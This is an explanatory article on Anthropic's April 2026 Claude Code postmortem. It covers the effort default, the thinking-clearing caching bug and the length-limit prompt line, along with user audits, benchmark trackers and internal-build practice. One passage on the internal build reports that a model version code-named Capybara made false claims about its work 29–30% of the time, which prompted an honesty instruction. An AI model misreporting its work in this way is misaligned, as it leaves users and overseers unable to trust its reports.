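# Anthropic's process changes after the April 2026 Claude Code quality postmortem

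## Claude Code and the three changes that lowered its quality

Claude Code is a programming assistant from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, and it reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until the task is done. In March and April 2026, many of its users complained that it had become worse at this. In an engineering postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made to the software around the model. The company ended the postmortem with a list of what it would do differently.

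Changes to the software around a model can make its work worse even when the model stays the same.

### What goes into one request

A language model on its own can only answer with text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, tools let it act by opening files, editing them, running commands and searching the web. Asked to fix a failing test, Claude might run the tests, read the error, look for the relevant code, change it and run the tests again. The model uses the result of each step to choose the next. The harness is the software that supplies the tools and instructions and keeps the conversation. Anthropic's *Glossary* states that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." In March 2026, Claude Code mainly used Sonnet 4.6, for everyday coding, and the stronger Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April.

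A conversation with Claude Code is called a session and consists of turns. A turn starts when the user sends a message and ends when Claude finishes responding, however many tools it uses in between.

The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time through the API, the interface programs use to reach Anthropic's models. Anything the harness leaves out is unavailable to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* gives the order of the contents. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions, comes first, together with the tool definitions. Project context comes next, including CLAUDE.md, a file in which developers write down their project's conventions. The conversation comes last and includes the user's messages, Claude's replies and the output of every tool.

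Claude models can think in writing before they answer or act, and this thinking becomes part of the conversation. The API returns it in encrypted blocks, which make up the thinking history. Programs that use the API send the blocks back with each exchange so that Claude has the full context, as Anthropic explains on a support page. Without them, the model can still read which files it changed, but often not why.

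The harness also sends a value for reasoning effort. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The setting affects everything the model produces, so a lower level means less thinking and fewer, terser tool calls. It is a signal rather than a fixed budget, and at low effort Claude still thinks about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level. If the user hasn't chosen a level, Claude Code sends its default.

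Sending the whole conversation every time would be slow and expensive without prompt caching. The API stores the input it has processed, and if the next request begins in exactly the same way, it reuses the stored part and processes only what is new. A change near the start of a request causes a cache miss, and the API has to process everything after the change again. For subscribers within their plan's usage, the stored input expires after an hour, and each request that uses it restarts the hour.

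Anthropic charges about 10% of the normal input price for each token (a piece of text of roughly a word or less) read from the cache. Writing a token to the one-hour cache costs twice the normal price, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. A token that misses the cache and has to be stored again therefore costs about twenty times as much as one that hits it. Subscribers pay a flat fee and draw on a usage limit, so for them these prices indicate only roughly how much more of that limit a miss uses.

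### Lower default effort, 4 March to 7 April

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Users soon reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. These long pauses also used many tokens. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks, without the very long pauses. Medium effort would also make users' usage limits last longer. On 4 March the company made it the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and explained why in a dialog in the product.

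Anthropic calibrates the effort levels along a curve, from faster, cheaper answers to more thinking and better output, and it deliberately moved the default toward the faster end. The new default applied to everyone who had never changed the setting. Because effort also governs tool calls, the model probably looked at less of these users' code before acting and thought less about it.

Soon after the rollout, users began reporting that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find by adding startup notices and an effort selector, and by bringing back "ultrathink", a keyword for asking the model to think harder. Most users still stayed on medium. On most models each effort level has its own cache, so raising the level in the middle of a long session also had a small hidden drawback, one complete cache miss.

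On 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision, which it called "the wrong tradeoff". By the time of the postmortem, the default was xhigh for Opus 4.7 and high for every other model. The two models that the cut had affected, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, have no xhigh level, so the reversal restored their old default.

### Old thinking cleared on every turn, 26 March to 10 April

The second change was meant to make it cheaper to return to an old session. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described the problem in a reply on Hacker News. Normally, Claude Code reads every message in a conversation except the newest from the cache, but if the user stays away for more than an hour, none of them can be read from it. In Cherny's extreme example, the API would have to write a session of 900,000 tokens back to the cache all at once, which would use a significant part of the user's limit. At the list prices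 above, reading those tokens from the cache costs as much as 90,000 ordinary input tokens, while writing them back costs as much as 1.8 million.

The team had tried telling users about this on social media, and then adding a tip in the product that recommended clearing old conversations before continuing. It also tried leaving old tool results, old messages or old thinking out of the context after a break. Cherny wrote that leaving out the thinking "performed the best", but didn't say how this was measured.

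Anthropic says in the postmortem's summary that the purpose was to reduce latency, and in the detailed account that it was to reduce users' cost. A Hacker News commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to save money on idle sessions and that latency was a convenient excuse. These motives are hard to separate from outside, because sending fewer uncached tokens makes the reply faster, uses less of the user's limit and saves Anthropic computing power.

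Claude Code was meant to drop older reasoning from the first request after a session had been idle for over an hour, since that request would miss the cache anyway. It would then go back to sending the reasoning in full.

Claude Code cleared the thinking with an existing API setting, `clear_thinking_20251015`, set to keep one block. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 normally keep all earlier thinking, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*, but this setting overrides that. The API removes the blocks on Anthropic's servers just before the prompt reaches the model, while the program that sent the request keeps its complete copy. A developer who looked through the saved conversation would therefore probably have found nothing missing.

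The setting stayed on when it should have turned off. Once a session had passed the one-hour mark, every later request until the user closed the program made the API discard all but the most recent block of reasoning.

Suppose a developer with a subscription is fixing a login page. On turn 1 the model traces the bug to how cookies expire. On turn 2 it rules out changing a shared helper function because the payment page also uses it, and edits the login code instead. On turn 3 it writes a test. For simplicity, each turn has one block of reasoning. The developer leaves the session open during a ninety-minute lunch, then sends three more messages a few minutes apart.

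| Request | Earlier reasoning the model receives | What happens in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 3, before lunch | Turns 1 and 2 | Hit: the API processes only the new material |
| Turn 4, after lunch | Turn 3 only | Full miss, because the stored input has expired |
| Turn 5 | Turn 4 only | Miss from the point where the reasoning of turn 3 used to stand |
| Turn 6 | Turn 5 only | Miss from the point where the reasoning of turn 4 used to stand |

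The loss on turn 4 was intended, but Claude Code should have stopped clearing by turn 5 so that new reasoning could accumulate. Instead it kept clearing, and the model had the reasoning of only one turn at a time. The model still received every message, edit and test result. But the thought about the payment page was gone unless the model had mentioned it in a visible reply, and on turn 6 it might well change the shared helper after all. Users reported this behavior as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

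If the developer sent a follow-up message while Claude was using a tool, the message counted as a new turn, and the API then dropped the reasoning behind the work in progress as well.

The request of turn 5 omits the reasoning of turn 3, which the request of turn 4 contained. Because the cache requires an exact match, the API has to process everything after that gap again at the high price. The same thing happens on turn 6, with the gap one turn later. Both requests come only minutes after the previous ones, so almost everything in them should have been a cache hit. The number of tokens reprocessed depends on how much file content and test output follows the gap, and Anthropic gave no figure. The company wrote that it believes these misses explain the separate complaints about usage limits running out faster than expected, although the feature was meant to reduce how much of their limits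 returning users consumed.

The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released the fix on 10 April in version 2.1.101. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code downloads updates in the background but applies them only at the next launch, so a session left open from before the release may have kept losing its reasoning afterwards.

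Some developers normally work in stale sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as the postmortem, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted eleven such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in fresh ones. He is an unusually heavy user, but heavy users were the most exposed to the bug.

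The cost of returning to a long session remained a problem after the fix, and Anthropic later addressed it differently. The *Claude Code changelog* entry for 30 October 2026 lists "idle compaction" for the desktop app and VS Code. Claude Code now summarizes a conversation of 200,000 tokens or more if it sits idle. The next message uses the summary if the cache has expired by then.

### A length limit in the system prompt, 16 to 20 April

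Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. Anthropic noted this at launch, saying that the longer output makes the model smarter on hard problems but also uses more tokens. A few weeks before the release, the company began adjusting Claude Code to the new model. It addressed the verbosity through training, the system prompt, and changes to how the product displays thinking.

One addition to the system prompt lowered Claude Code's quality. It began "Length limits: keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words." A second sentence read "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." InfoQ put both limits in quotation marks but changed the wording and left out the exception for tasks that require more detail, which makes the instruction look stricter than it was.

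Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, found no regression in the evals it ran, and shipped it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The line was written with Opus 4.7 in mind, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 received it too. While investigating the complaints, the company ran ablations on a broader set of evals, removing single lines from the system prompt to measure their effect. On one eval, the line lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed it in version 2.1.116, released on 20 April.

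The reason a length limit would hurt the code is less clear than the mechanism of the caching bug. Anthropic's only explanation was that the limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. One plausible reading is that the model uses the text between tool calls to work things out, and 25 words leave little room for that.

InfoQ also reported that a Reddit user found verbosity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic announced the revert. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not from the line Anthropic removed. They suggest that other requests for brevity remained in the prompt, which is consistent with Anthropic having removed that line.

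### The extent of the damage and Anthropic's commitments

The three changes affected different users at different times. The lower default effort level affected anyone who had not chosen a level, while the caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. From 26 March to 7 April, a user could experience both. Between 10 and 16 April, the current version contained none of the three changes. Anthropic then added the length limit. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which was hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

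The faults also affected two other products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The SDK, a toolkit developers use to build their own agents, contains a copy of Claude Code and runs the same loop, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, so it is unsurprising that it inherited the faults. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. The company says that the API and the inference layer, the systems that run the models, were unaffected. This fits the account of the caching bug, in which the API carried out the instruction it received, but Claude Code mistakenly kept sending it.

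The postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), has since moved to the research section of Anthropic's website. The copy there has a modification date of 18 October 2026 and the same title, section headings and opening paragraphs as the April text.

Press summaries of the commitments differ from the original in places. InfoQ, for example, lists a promise to version system prompt changes more carefully, which is not among those Anthropic made in April. In the company's own terms, with its words in quotation marks, they were these:

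- Internal use: Anthropic will see to it that "a larger share of internal staff" work with the same build of Claude Code that customers run, and not with the one in which the company tries out new features.
- Code review: it will improve Code Review, its automated tool for finding bugs in proposed changes, and ship the improved version to customers. It is adding "support for additional repositories as context for code reviews".
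- System prompt: it will run "a broad suite of per-model evals for every system prompt change" and continue ablations "to understand the impact of each line". It has built tooling that makes prompt changes "easier to review and audit", and has added guidance to its own CLAUDE.md so that changes meant for one model apply only to that model.
- Releases: for any change "that could trade off against intelligence" it will add "soak periods, a broader eval suite, and gradual rollouts".
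- Communication: it has created the account @ClaudeDevs on X to explain product decisions and the reasoning behind them, and will share the same updates "in centralized threads on GitHub".

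## How users noticed the decline first

Users complained about Claude Code for weeks before Anthropic could explain what was wrong. Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems through its employees' own use of the product or its evals. Based on the dates in the postmortem, the lower default effort lasted 34 days, the caching bug 15 days, and the length limit 4 days.

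The first of these periods may have been longer for some users. According to VentureBeat, the 7 April changelog entry records a rise in the default to high for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who pay through an API key or a cloud provider. It does not list individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. The postmortem establishes only that everyone had the higher default by 23 April.

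### Complaints and replies before the postmortem

Several changes in March could have annoyed the same users. On 26 March, the day the caching bug shipped, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team announced that, because of growing demand, subscribers would use up their five-hour session limits faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. Shihipar expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Subscribers whose limits ran out early that week had no way to tell whether the new rule or the bug was responsible.

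GitHub user seanGSISG analyzed nearly 120,000 API calls and concluded that cached input had begun to expire after five minutes instead of an hour in early March. According to VentureBeat, Jarred Sumner replied for Anthropic that the company had deliberately made a change on 6 March. He argued that writing to a one-hour cache costs more and saves money only if later requests reuse the cached input often enough.

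The complaint that drew the most attention came on 2 April, when Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed an issue on Claude Code's GitHub page. She said the tool had been "unusable for complex engineering tasks" since its February updates. The issue soon received more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Unlike most complaints, it included a long statistical analysis.

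Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and copied the reply to Hacker News under the username bcherny. Cherny thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion, saying that hiding the model's thinking in Claude Code was "a UI-only change" that did not affect the thinking itself. Two other changes could have affected how much the model thought. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking, in which the model determined how long to think, and in early March the default effort had dropped to medium. Cherny called medium a "sweet spot" for most users, told those who wanted more to raise the setting, and promised to test high effort as the default for Team and Enterprise customers. One developer replied that they had learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work.

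Cherny answered "This is false" to the charge on X that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code. On 11 April Shihipar wrote that Anthropic does not degrade its models to cope with demand and that it had found no evidence for the strongest claims circulating. Both denials were about deliberate or hidden weakening of the model, and the postmortem later upheld them on that point. But Anthropic had released the fix for the caching bug the day before Shihipar's reply, and it did not explain that bug to users until 23 April.

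Meanwhile the complaints had reached the general press. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quoted Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to max and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" over two weeks. The default setting can't explain his experience because he had overridden it, but the caching bug might, since it was active for much of that time. After the postmortem, Fortune (2026) reported that some users had canceled their subscriptions and that users had felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

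### What Laurenzo's audit measured

Laurenzo's issue drew on 6,852 session files with 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a document by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), contains the same tables, method and totals. Claude wrote that document from the developer's logs of four projects, which run from 30 January to 1 April. The work was systems programming, in sessions where agents ran for half an hour or more without help and had to follow more than 5,000 words of project rules. The audit therefore follows one demanding user's work closely but can't show how many others had the same experience.

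Its central measure was the number of files the model read per edit. In the early weeks, the model typically read the file it was going to change, then read related files and tests and searched the project for other uses of the code. Later it often read only the file it was changing, and sometimes it didn't read even that file. One visible result was new code inserted between a comment and the function the comment described.

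| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The share of changes in which the model rewrote a whole file instead of editing part of it rose from 4.9% to 10%. The developer also wrote a script that stopped Claude from ending its work with phrases such as "should I continue?" or "good stopping point", and it triggered 173 times between 8 and 25 March. In prompts, the developer used "great" and "please" about half as often as before.

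The audit estimated how much the model was thinking from the signature attached to each thinking block, a string that stays in the log even when the text does not. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length correlated with text length at 0.971. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March.

The audit concluded that Claude needs long thinking for complex work and that Anthropic had cut it. Without long thinking, Claude would take the easiest step and edit code before reading it. The audit also linked the decline to the hiding of Claude's thinking. It argued that Anthropic was rationing thinking based on server load, and warned that this didn't reduce the load because bad answers lead to more requests.

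### Where the postmortem agrees with the audit

The postmortem supports the basic complaint that Claude Code got worse in March. One cause was a lower effort setting, which reduces thinking. Effort also affects tool calls, so fewer reads before each edit is roughly what one would expect.

The timing fits much less well. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes, and were at 2.5 in the week of that change. Adaptive thinking arrived closer to the drop, and Cherny had said it probably affected thinking depth, but the postmortem does not list it among the causes. Opus 4.6 was also new in February, and the audit's tables do not separate sessions by model, so the "good" period may partly reflect an older model.

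The audit's own numbers support Cherny on the hiding of thinking. Claude Code hid almost none of the thinking before 5 March and all of it from 12 March. The estimated median thinking block was about 560 characters just before the change and about 600 after it, so the model seems to have thought as much when its thinking was hidden. The lower default effort made no visible difference to the length of thinking in these sessions either, perhaps because the developer had chosen an effort level or because the median is too crude to show the change.

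The caching bug overlaps only with the last week of the logs. From 24 March to 1 April the rate of interruptions nearly doubled again, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, which is consistent with the bug. But Anthropic found that a change in how it displayed thinking had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. If this was the change Laurenzo complained about, the bug may never have affected the audited sessions. Anthropic introduced the length limit two weeks after the logs end.

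The postmortem contradicts the claim about rationing, since Anthropic states that the systems running the models were unaffected. The audit's evidence for the claim was also weak. After 8 March, the estimated thinking was longer during working hours than in the evening and at night, the opposite of what peak-hour throttling would cause. The audit's most striking figure, for 1 a.m., was based on 13 blocks.

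A bigger difficulty is that the developer's way of working changed at the same time. In February they ran one to three sessions at once, and in early March they began running five to ten or more, across ten projects. The percentages in the audit imply about 1,160 edits in the good period and nearly 15,000 in the bad one. Running more parallel agents on newer projects could well have caused more mistakes and interruptions even if Claude Code had not changed. The baseline is also short, because Claude had deleted the January logs that held much of the earlier work.

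Some of the numbers are unreliable. The audit lists 5,608 prompts for February but only 1,498 API requests, although a prompt normally needs at least one request, so the 80-fold rise in requests from February to March must be far too high. The script's count of zero interventions before 8 March doesn't mean much if the developer wrote the script in response to the decline. The script's total is 173 interventions, but its five categories add up to 149.

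The drop in reading is harder to dismiss because it is large and comes from logged tool calls, which do not depend on whether the thinking is visible. The audit is good evidence that something had changed for this developer, but it does not clearly show what.

### What the daily benchmarks showed

The company MarginLab ran a neutral daily test that might have settled whether Claude Code was getting worse. It had set up the tracker after Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker ran 50 programming tasks a day from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro, directly in Claude Code. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it always used the latest release, so it tested much the same software as Claude Code's users had.

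The tracker raised no alarm in early April. StanAngeloff started a Hacker News discussion of Laurenzo's issue under its title, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, and a commenter there pointed out that the tracker's status was still nominal while complaints were at their height.

The margins of error explain part of this. If an agent solves about half of its tasks, the standard error of its score on *n* tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). For 50 tasks this is about 7 percentage points, and the 95% margin is roughly twice that, so MarginLab required a change of 13.8 points before it called one day's result significant. The threshold was 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks, about a month's worth.

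MarginLab's tracker ran about 200 tasks while the length limit was live. The margin of error for that many tasks is around 7 points, so the tracker could hardly have detected a 3% drop. It also could not have detected the caching bug if each task ran without an hour's break, as is usual. The lower default effort lasted long enough for a monthly average to show a drop of about three points, provided that the tracker ran at the default level. The tracker showed no drop, which is consistent with Anthropic's tests that had found medium effort only slightly worse.

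A second tracker comes from a vendor of access to AI models, so its author has an interest in people switching between them. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* puts the baseline pass rate at about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7, using the median of the first 14 days after each model's release. The Opus 4.7 baseline was 11 points higher even though its 14 days include the four with the length limit. A new model can hide a regression in the harness if both are released on the same day. Brown reports no decline within the Opus 4.6 period but gives no daily scores for March or April.

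### What users can see that a test suite can't

Benchmark tasks tend to be short and separate, while users stay with the same project for months. They return to an open session after lunch, change direction halfway through, and ask for a follow-up to yesterday's work. Users will therefore run into a fault that appears only after an hour's pause every day, even though a benchmark suite without pauses can't trigger it.

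Users also have to keep working with the code afterwards. A test suite usually checks whether code works, but working code can still be hard to build on. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on a program over many rounds, measures how much the program's structure erodes and how bloated its code becomes. It found that these problems accumulate from round to round. The research organization METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, and concluded that many of those that pass a well-known benchmark's automated grader would not be accepted into the real project. The maintainers could object to poor code quality or damage elsewhere in the program even when a change passed the grader.

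Experienced users can also compare Claude's current behavior with how they remember it working. Someone who has given Claude the same sort of task in the same project for two months will notice when it stops reading the tests first, even if the final answer still passes. A pass rate doesn't record this kind of change, although memory can't reliably detect small differences.

Users also run far more sessions than a test suite does, so they are more likely to encounter rare faults. Suppose a fault spoils one session in 1,000. A suite of 500 runs will miss it about 60% of the time, and if it does turn up, one failure in 500 looks like chance. Across 100,000 real sessions, the same fault will spoil about 100, and some of the affected users will write about it.

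Controlled research suggests that Claude Code is not a special case. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of another harness, Qwen Code, on 50 tasks each with the same model. The success rate did not improve significantly over the releases, but later ones used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Every specific regression they traced had passed all of the project's automated checks. They note that users regularly report such declines and consistently blame the model. Many Claude Code users did the same in spring 2026, when the product had become worse but the model had not.

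### Why a wave of complaints is weak evidence

Anthropic understandably found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. Brown observes that every few weeks, a thread asking whether Claude Code is getting worse attracts a lot of attention. As people get used to a new model, they give it harder tasks and notice its mistakes more.

Some of the complaints that spring can't have come from Claude Code's faults. *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, a post by Peter_Jaeger on the forum of Cursor, a different harness, described buggy code and plans that the model abandoned halfway, much as Claude Code's users did. Cursor has its own instructions and handles conversations in its own way, and the reply in the thread gave Cursor's default reasoning level as high. Either something else was wrong there, or these were the occasional bad results that users ordinarily get.

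Benchmark comparisons could also be misleading. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a hallucination benchmark, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. VentureBeat reported that the score on the six tasks common to both tests had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%.

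A surge of complaints can be weak evidence of a regression. In an invented example, a company releases a new version every week for 100 weeks, and 10 of the releases contain a serious regression. Complaints surge after 8 of those 10, but also after 27 of the 90 sound releases, because of a price change, an outage or a widely shared post. Only 8 of the 35 surges, or 23%, follow a real regression. A surge therefore raises the probability of a regression from 10% to 23%, which is reason to investigate but hardly enough to withdraw a release.

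Now suppose that for 5 of the 10 bad releases, a user posts exact steps that fail on the new version and work on the old one. This also happens for one of the 90 sound releases, because of a quirk in the user's setup. Five of the six examples, or 83%, then point to a real regression. Such steps are useful evidence because they rarely appear when nothing is wrong, and an engineer can rerun them. Complaints are common even when a release is sound, and a thousand of them are weaker evidence than they seem, since many people write only after reading that others have the same trouble.

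Claude Code users can send Anthropic a report with the `/feedback` command. During the argument over Laurenzo's issue, a Hacker News user supplied the IDs of five such reports, and Cherny read the transcripts. Every request had been sent at high effort, so the default effort setting was not the cause. Claude had done no thinking in the turns where it made things up, such as the version of a payment API, while the turns with long thinking were correct. Adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little thinking, and Cherny suggested turning it off until the team had investigated. The user did so and soon posted new sessions that had gone just as badly.

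Five transcripts had ruled out one explanation and suggested another to test, while the thousands of reactions to Laurenzo's issue could do neither. In the postmortem, Anthropic credited its ability to find and fix the three faults to the people who had used `/feedback` or posted specific, reproducible examples.

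## Having staff use the public build

Anthropic's employees use Claude Code every day and can complain directly to the people who build it, but customers noticed the decline in quality first. Anthropic therefore began its list of commitments with a promise to have staff use the public build.

### What a company learns from its own product

Software companies call this kind of testing dogfooding. Anthropic calls it antfooding because its employees are nicknamed "ants". It produces a lot of feedback. Cat Wu, then Claude Code's head of product, said the internal feedback channel got a message every five minutes, according to Every's *how to use claude code like the people who built it*.

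Internal use helps most when nobody knows yet what to measure. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar gives the example of the tool Claude uses to ask the user a question. It is hard to write an eval for good questions, and the team had few evals at the time, so they relied mostly on using the tool. *Engineering at AI Speed*, Wolff's 2025 conference talk about Claude Code, presents dogfooding as vital, along with quickly withdrawing features that don't work out.

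All of this depends on employees running what customers run. Otherwise, a lack of complaints from employees is evidence about a different product. They also need to use it in similar ways, which is harder to arrange. Wu told Willison that she hadn't understood the appeal of Remote Control, which lets people steer a session on their own computer from a phone, because she starts her tasks in the cloud. Her own use would therefore never have revealed a fault in that feature. After the rollout, many people told her that they leave their laptop plugged in every night and direct Claude Code from the couch.

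### How the internal build differed

In spring 2026, the internal build differed from the public one by design. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, a chapter of an online book about Claude Code's source code, describes the differences in detail. That code lists Opus 4.6 as the newest model, so it dates from roughly the period of the complaints.

Employee-only sections of the code are marked with a condition. The build tool deletes these sections when Anthropic builds the program for customers, so no setting in the public build can turn them on.

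Some of the deleted sections were system prompt instructions. In employees' copies, these told Claude to check that its work ran before calling a task complete, to speak up if a request rested on a misconception, and to report failing tests honestly. According to a comment in the code, the honesty instruction was added because version 8 of a model code-named Capybara made false claims 29–30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for version 4. Other comments indicate that Anthropic planned to give customers the first two instructions once an A/B test had validated them.

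Employees may therefore have seen a more careful Claude Code than customers did. How much this mattered depends on what Capybara was. The chapter takes it to be one of the 4.5 or 4.6 models, but it could also have been an unreleased model. In that case, some employees were using a different model from customers. The code provides for an employee-only list of models with its own default.

Even identical copies of Claude Code can behave differently, because the program fetches feature flags from a server. Anthropic uses these flags to turn a function on for some users and off for others without a new release. Employees, unlike customers, could also override any flag on their own machines.

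### Two experiments that hid the caching bug

Anthropic's staff did not catch the caching bug while using Claude Code internally before release. The bug made Claude lose earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic then had trouble reproducing the bug, which it attributed to two unrelated experiments.

One was a server-side message queuing experiment limited to employees. Anthropic didn't explain how it interfered. Message queuing usually means holding a message sent while the program is busy, and some of the bug's worst effects occurred in that situation. If the server handled employees' messages differently, they may not have triggered those effects. Since the experiment ran on the server, switching to the public build would not necessarily have removed an employee from it.

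The other experiment changed how Claude Code displays thinking, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic missed the bug even though it tested external builds. The company didn't say whether the change also suppressed the bug in customers' command-line sessions. If it did, the bug mainly affected the remaining command-line sessions and people using Claude through other products, such as the Agent SDK.

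So the public build removes only some of the differences that matter:

| Part of the setup | How an employee's could differ | Does the public build remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Extra prompt instructions, features under test | Yes |
| Feature flags | Different values for employees, local overrides | Only the overrides |
| Server | Internal experiments, such as the one on message queuing | No |
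| Settings and habits | A chosen effort level, fewer idle sessions | No |

Many people have to use the product normally for someone to notice a rare fault. To reproduce it, though, an engineer needs one machine that matches the complaining customer's, including the flags and any server-side experiments. The two experiments mainly made the bug harder to reproduce, and moving more employees to the public build does little about that.

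The public build also probably wouldn't have exposed the other two changes. The measured effect of the length limit was too small to notice in daily work, and the lower default effort didn't affect employees who had chosen their own level, whichever build they ran.

### What "a larger share" leaves open

Anthropic promised that "a larger share of internal staff" would use the exact public build, but gave no current share, target, deadline or way of measuring progress. An increase from 5% to 6%, for example, would keep the promise, and outsiders can't see which build employees use.

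The missing number matters because a small group may produce too few reports to stand out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 employees use Claude Code and 100 of them are on the public build. Each day, 30 of those 100 return to a session that has been idle for more than an hour. An experiment hides the bug from nine out of ten of them, so only three experience it. If one in ten of those recognizes the forgetfulness as a fault and reports it, the company gets about one report every three days.

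With half of the employees on the public build, the company would get 1.5 reports a day. That is still very few for a channel that receives a message every five minutes, or nearly a hundred in an eight-hour day. If the company kept the share at 10% and took those employees out of the experiment, it would get three reports a day. In this example, matching the rest of the customer's setup produces more reports than a fivefold increase in the share.

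### New features still go to employees first

Later accounts of how the team works emphasize early internal use. In July 2026 Wu told Willison that new features go to everyone at Anthropic, and to some early customers, before they go to the public. A feature has to reach set levels of active users and retention before Anthropic releases it publicly. *How the Claude Code team does code review*, which Wang (2026) wrote with two colleagues and published in October, describes much the same order. Its diagram shows a typical change running behind a flag for employees first and then going out to customers gradually, with no step in which employees switch back to the public build.

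Giving features to employees first has advantages. Employees had auto mode from January, and the public got it on 24 March. In this mode, a second model, instead of the user, decides whether Claude may take an action. Anthropic used the months in between to write evals and have outside testers attack the feature. But during that time, employees who used auto mode worked differently from customers.

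The bar for retention would also not have helped with the faults of that spring. People can drop a new feature they dislike, but they don't choose whether to adopt a line in the system prompt or a rule for clearing old reasoning, so there is no retention to measure. At most, employees might use Claude Code a little less overall, which could have many other causes.

One exchange in July suggests that the two versions are hard to keep track of. Willison asked whether Claude Code was still not using the new version of Bun, the software it runs on, which Anthropic had rewritten in the Rust programming language. Shihipar answered that the internal version was using it. Willison later added that the public version seemed to have been using it since 17 June.

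Employees' work is also moving to other products. By July, an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works inside the chat program Slack, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Wu still recommended Claude Code for the most complex tasks. But engineers who do less of their ordinary work in Claude Code can learn less about it, even if they all have the public build installed.

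This doesn't show that Anthropic broke its promise, since more employees may well use the public build now than in April. But if new features go to everyone in the company first, employees on the public build must either get those features through flags, which makes their setup different from customers', or switch between two versions.

### How a company could do both

The simplest arrangement is to split staff into two groups. The developers of Claude Code need the version with new features, but someone in finance or legal who writes the occasional script does not, so the company could put such people on the public build without much loss. However, they may be light users, and heavy users with long sessions were the most exposed to the caching bug. The public group would therefore also need some engineers with large projects.

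It would be better to choose the group at random from everyone who can do without the test version. The company could then compare complaints per session between the two groups. If people on the test version complain more, something in it is probably worse, and customers don't have it yet. A fault already in both versions would not show up in this comparison, so the company would also have to compare the public group's complaint rate with that group's earlier rate.

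A rotation would spread the inconvenience. Each employee might spend one month in six on the public build, which would keep about 17% of the staff on it at any time. A month is long enough to include many idle sessions and at least a few difficult tasks. But people who have just switched will notice the missing features most, and have no recent experience of the public build to compare against. A permanent group is better at noticing slow decline, so a company could keep a small one and rotate the rest of the staff.

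In either arrangement, the public group should get the same flags as customers, stay out of internal experiments and leave most settings at their defaults. Ideally, its members should also have a subscriber's usage limits. The caching bug probably used up customers' limits faster, and an employee without a limit would have missed that symptom.

### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

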